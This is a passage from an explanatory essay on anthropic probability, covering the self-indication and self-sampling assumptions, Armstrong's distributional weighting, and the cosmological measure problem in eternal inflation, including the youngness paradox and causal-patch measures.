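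The other choice is when to apply the factor. Suppose a world has three kinds of agent, with shares 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the first two are about to see a green light. An equally probable rival world has only one kind, who will also see green. If you apply the factor before the light comes on, it is 8/3 for the first world, and seeing green multiplies that world's weight by 3/4, so you favour it by 2 to 1. If you wait until you have seen green, the remaining shares are 2/3 and 1/3, the factor is 9/5, and you favour the first world by 1.8 to 1. Armstrong proves that the ratio between the early and late weights averages 1 over the possible observations, so waiting introduces no systematic bias. Individual answers still depend on the timing, and he suggests the start of each agent's history as a natural time to apply the factor.

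The factors can also grow without limit from one world to the next, as in the coin-tossing example. Armstrong prevents this by requiring that, in every world, some kind of agent has at least a fixed minimum share. If that minimum is one in a thousand, no factor can exceed a million. He concludes that distributional SIA is fairly neutral about whether the universe is infinite, because the answer depends on whether you count identical agents in distant places as one kind or many.

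### Does SIA turn into SSA?

*SIA becomes SSA in the multiverse* argues that the two rules merge if every possible observer exists somewhere. SIA concerns possible observers and SSA actual ones, and in that case they are the same people. Your existence then tells you nothing further about the world, which leaves SSA with your exact copies as the reference class.

An infinite universe changes little for random events. If the coin in Sleeping Beauty lands heads in half of infinitely many experiments, two wakings in three follow tails, as long as you count the experiments in an order that ignores the results. A random waking therefore has a 1/3 probability of following heads, which is SIA's usual answer. The merger matters for theories, because only one theory is true. SIA favours theories on which life arises easily everywhere if the universe is finite. In an infinite universe, according to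 the post, you should expect to be in whatever part produces life most readily, but even there life might begin on only one planet in 10^100.

One commenter objected that if two theories both contain infinitely many people like you, but at a much higher density on one, SIA should favour the denser theory. The post's defender replied that the two infinities are equal in number, so counting can't separate them. In that case SIA would also favour whichever theory had the largest order of infinity, and would then have no further effect. The reply is correct about counting, but it doesn't rule out weighting theories by density from the start. Whether SIA becomes SSA depends on whether you accept that weighting.

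### The same difficulty in cosmology

Cosmologists call their version the *measure problem*. In some theories, the constants of nature differ between the infinitely many island universes that eternal inflation produces. To predict what we should observe, we need to know the proportion of universes with each value. Alan Guth, who proposed inflation in 1980, illustrated the difficulty to Quanta Magazine (2014) by noting that two-headed cows are rarer than one-headed cows in a single universe, but an endless multiverse has infinitely many of both.

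Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, uses the cosmological constant to show how much depends on the answer. This constant is the energy of empty space, which is thought to drive the accelerating expansion. Physicists expected it to be near a natural scale, the Planck density. In 1987, Steven Weinberg calculated that galaxies could not form if it were much more than 10^-118 of that scale, and astronomers later measured it at about 10^-120. Janssen compares this to a friend throwing 10^120 darts at a board that is solid concrete except for a tiny disc at the centre. Any dart that sticks must be close to the centre, but it is unlikely to be far closer than it needs to be, because a disc with a tenth of the radius has a hundredth of the area. The argument assumes that our universe is typical of those with galaxies, and "typical" has no meaning without a way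 of counting them.

One option is to count everything that happens before a certain time and then let that time grow. This resembles Armstrong's sphere, but the order matters far more, because an inflating universe expands so fast that most of what exists at any moment is new. Suppose, very conservatively, that the number of island universes doubles every second. Then, at any cut-off, observers who appear a minute sooner after their universe forms outnumber the others by 2^60, or about 10^18, to 1. We should therefore expect to live in an extremely young universe, but we don't. *Inflation and Eternal Inflation* (Guth) discusses this *youngness paradox* as a product of one particular way of measuring time.

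The same cut-off gives strange answers even about a fair coin. Suppose people throughout this multiverse go to sleep, and a coin toss decides whether each wakes after one minute or two. At any cut-off, far more one-minute sleepers than two-minute sleepers have woken, because nearly everyone who has gone to sleep did so in the last minute or two. By this reasoning, when you wake you should be almost certain that you slept for one minute, although you have learned nothing about the coin. Some defenders of cut-offs accept this as a bias towards results that arrive sooner.

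The choice of clock changes the size of these effects. If you measure time by how much space has stretched, fast-expanding regions gain a smaller advantage, and the bias towards youth is much milder. *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology* (2026) lists proper-time, scale-factor, causal-patch and light-cone measures as rules whose predictions vary widely. Thermometer errors are easier to handle because they don't depend on a universe's age or position, so any order that ignores the readings gives the same share of errors. Measures disagree most when the property you want to predict also affects how soon, or how often, a region is counted.

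### Counting one patch only

Some cosmologists avoid the choice of clock by counting only what a single observer could ever be in contact with. For us today, that region is the affectable universe, which ends at an event horizon if the expansion of space keeps accelerating. Its volume is finite, so there is no need to divide one infinite total by another.

Friedrich, Hebecker and Westphal (2024), in *End-of-the-World Branes and Inflationary Predictions for Rocky and Swampy Landscapes*, develop a measure of this kind. They assume that a patch bounded by a horizon has a finite number of independent quantum states, and take this to mean that different patches may be redundant descriptions of the same physics. If they are right, the exact copies of you beyond our horizon may not be additional people, and there would be a physical reason for confining anthropic problems to one region. But the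 assumption is far from established, and the argument for it does not come from anthropic reasoning.

Their method treats the multiverse as a network of universes that appear from nothing, change into one another and decay. The rates of these processes determine how probable each type of universe is. Two standard proposals for the rate of creation from nothing give very different results. One predicts the shortest period of inflation that still allows observers, which conflicts with observation. The other suggests that inflation produced gravitational waves that planned experiments could detect, so part of the theory can be tested.

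Infinity returns if some universes settle into a state where empty space has no energy. Such a universe has no horizon, and a single connected region could hold infinitely many observers. Friedrich and colleagues consider several escapes:

- Universes of this type might be impossible.
- Only some of their observers might count as independent. Just after inflation, nothing distinguishes such a universe from one that will have a horizon, so the limit on the number of states might apply to both.
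- The infinity might be real. Observers in these universes would then outnumber all others, and they predict that our dark energy would turn out to be of a type that changes over time.

### The state of the debate

No measure has general support. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) says that the problem has not been fully solved but that most approaches lead to similar conclusions. It finds that models of inflation designed to produce black holes soon after the Big Bang also allow eternal inflation, which creates two new types of universe beside the conventional one. If you weight by volume, the models no longer predict the conventional type, although it still exists. The paper adds that rejecting this weighting means also giving up a popular explanation of how inflation began, which relies on it too.

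In *Physical Predictions in Closed Quantum Gravity*, Nomura and Ugajin (2026) avoid the youngness paradox by taking probabilities directly from quantum mechanics, conditional on an observer's data, without adding up events across all of spacetime. But their method gives only relative probabilities unless the total is finite, and they have to assume that Boltzmann brains do not form in empty space. Janssen still described the measure problem as unsolved in June 2026. Azhar and colleagues set it aside, so their principle of indifference applies directly only to finite universes. They expect it to extend to infinite ones once physicists adopt a measure.

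Others doubt that a correct measure exists. Olum (2012), in *Is there any coherent measure for eternal inflation?*, questions whether any measure could be coherent, since every possible event happens infinitely often. Norton (2018), in *Eternal inflation*, argues that we can still reason about types of universe without having found a unique probability for each, using the weaker logic that governs a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets. The tickets in such a lottery can't have equal probabilities, because the total would be infinite if each probability were above zero and zero if each were zero. Renumbering the tickets can also turn the multiples of a thousand into the even numbers, so a logic that ignores the numbering has to treat the two sets alike. It is hard to see how a thermometer reading could be evidence under such a logic, since infinitely many astronomers read correctly and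 infinitely many don't.

*Against Many Worlds* (2026) extends a similar doubt from quantum mechanics to the cosmological multiverse and to anthropic arguments in general. It argues that you cannot derive probabilities for your own location from the structure of the physical world, and that any principle you add to get them is a bare postulate. Armstrong's growing sphere, his shares of different kinds of agent and the cosmologists' cut-offs would all be such postulates. This matters less for ordinary measurements, because any postulate that doesn't favour astronomers with unlucky data gives the same result. For the origin of life, postulates that seem equally natural give different answers about whether our existence is evidence at all.
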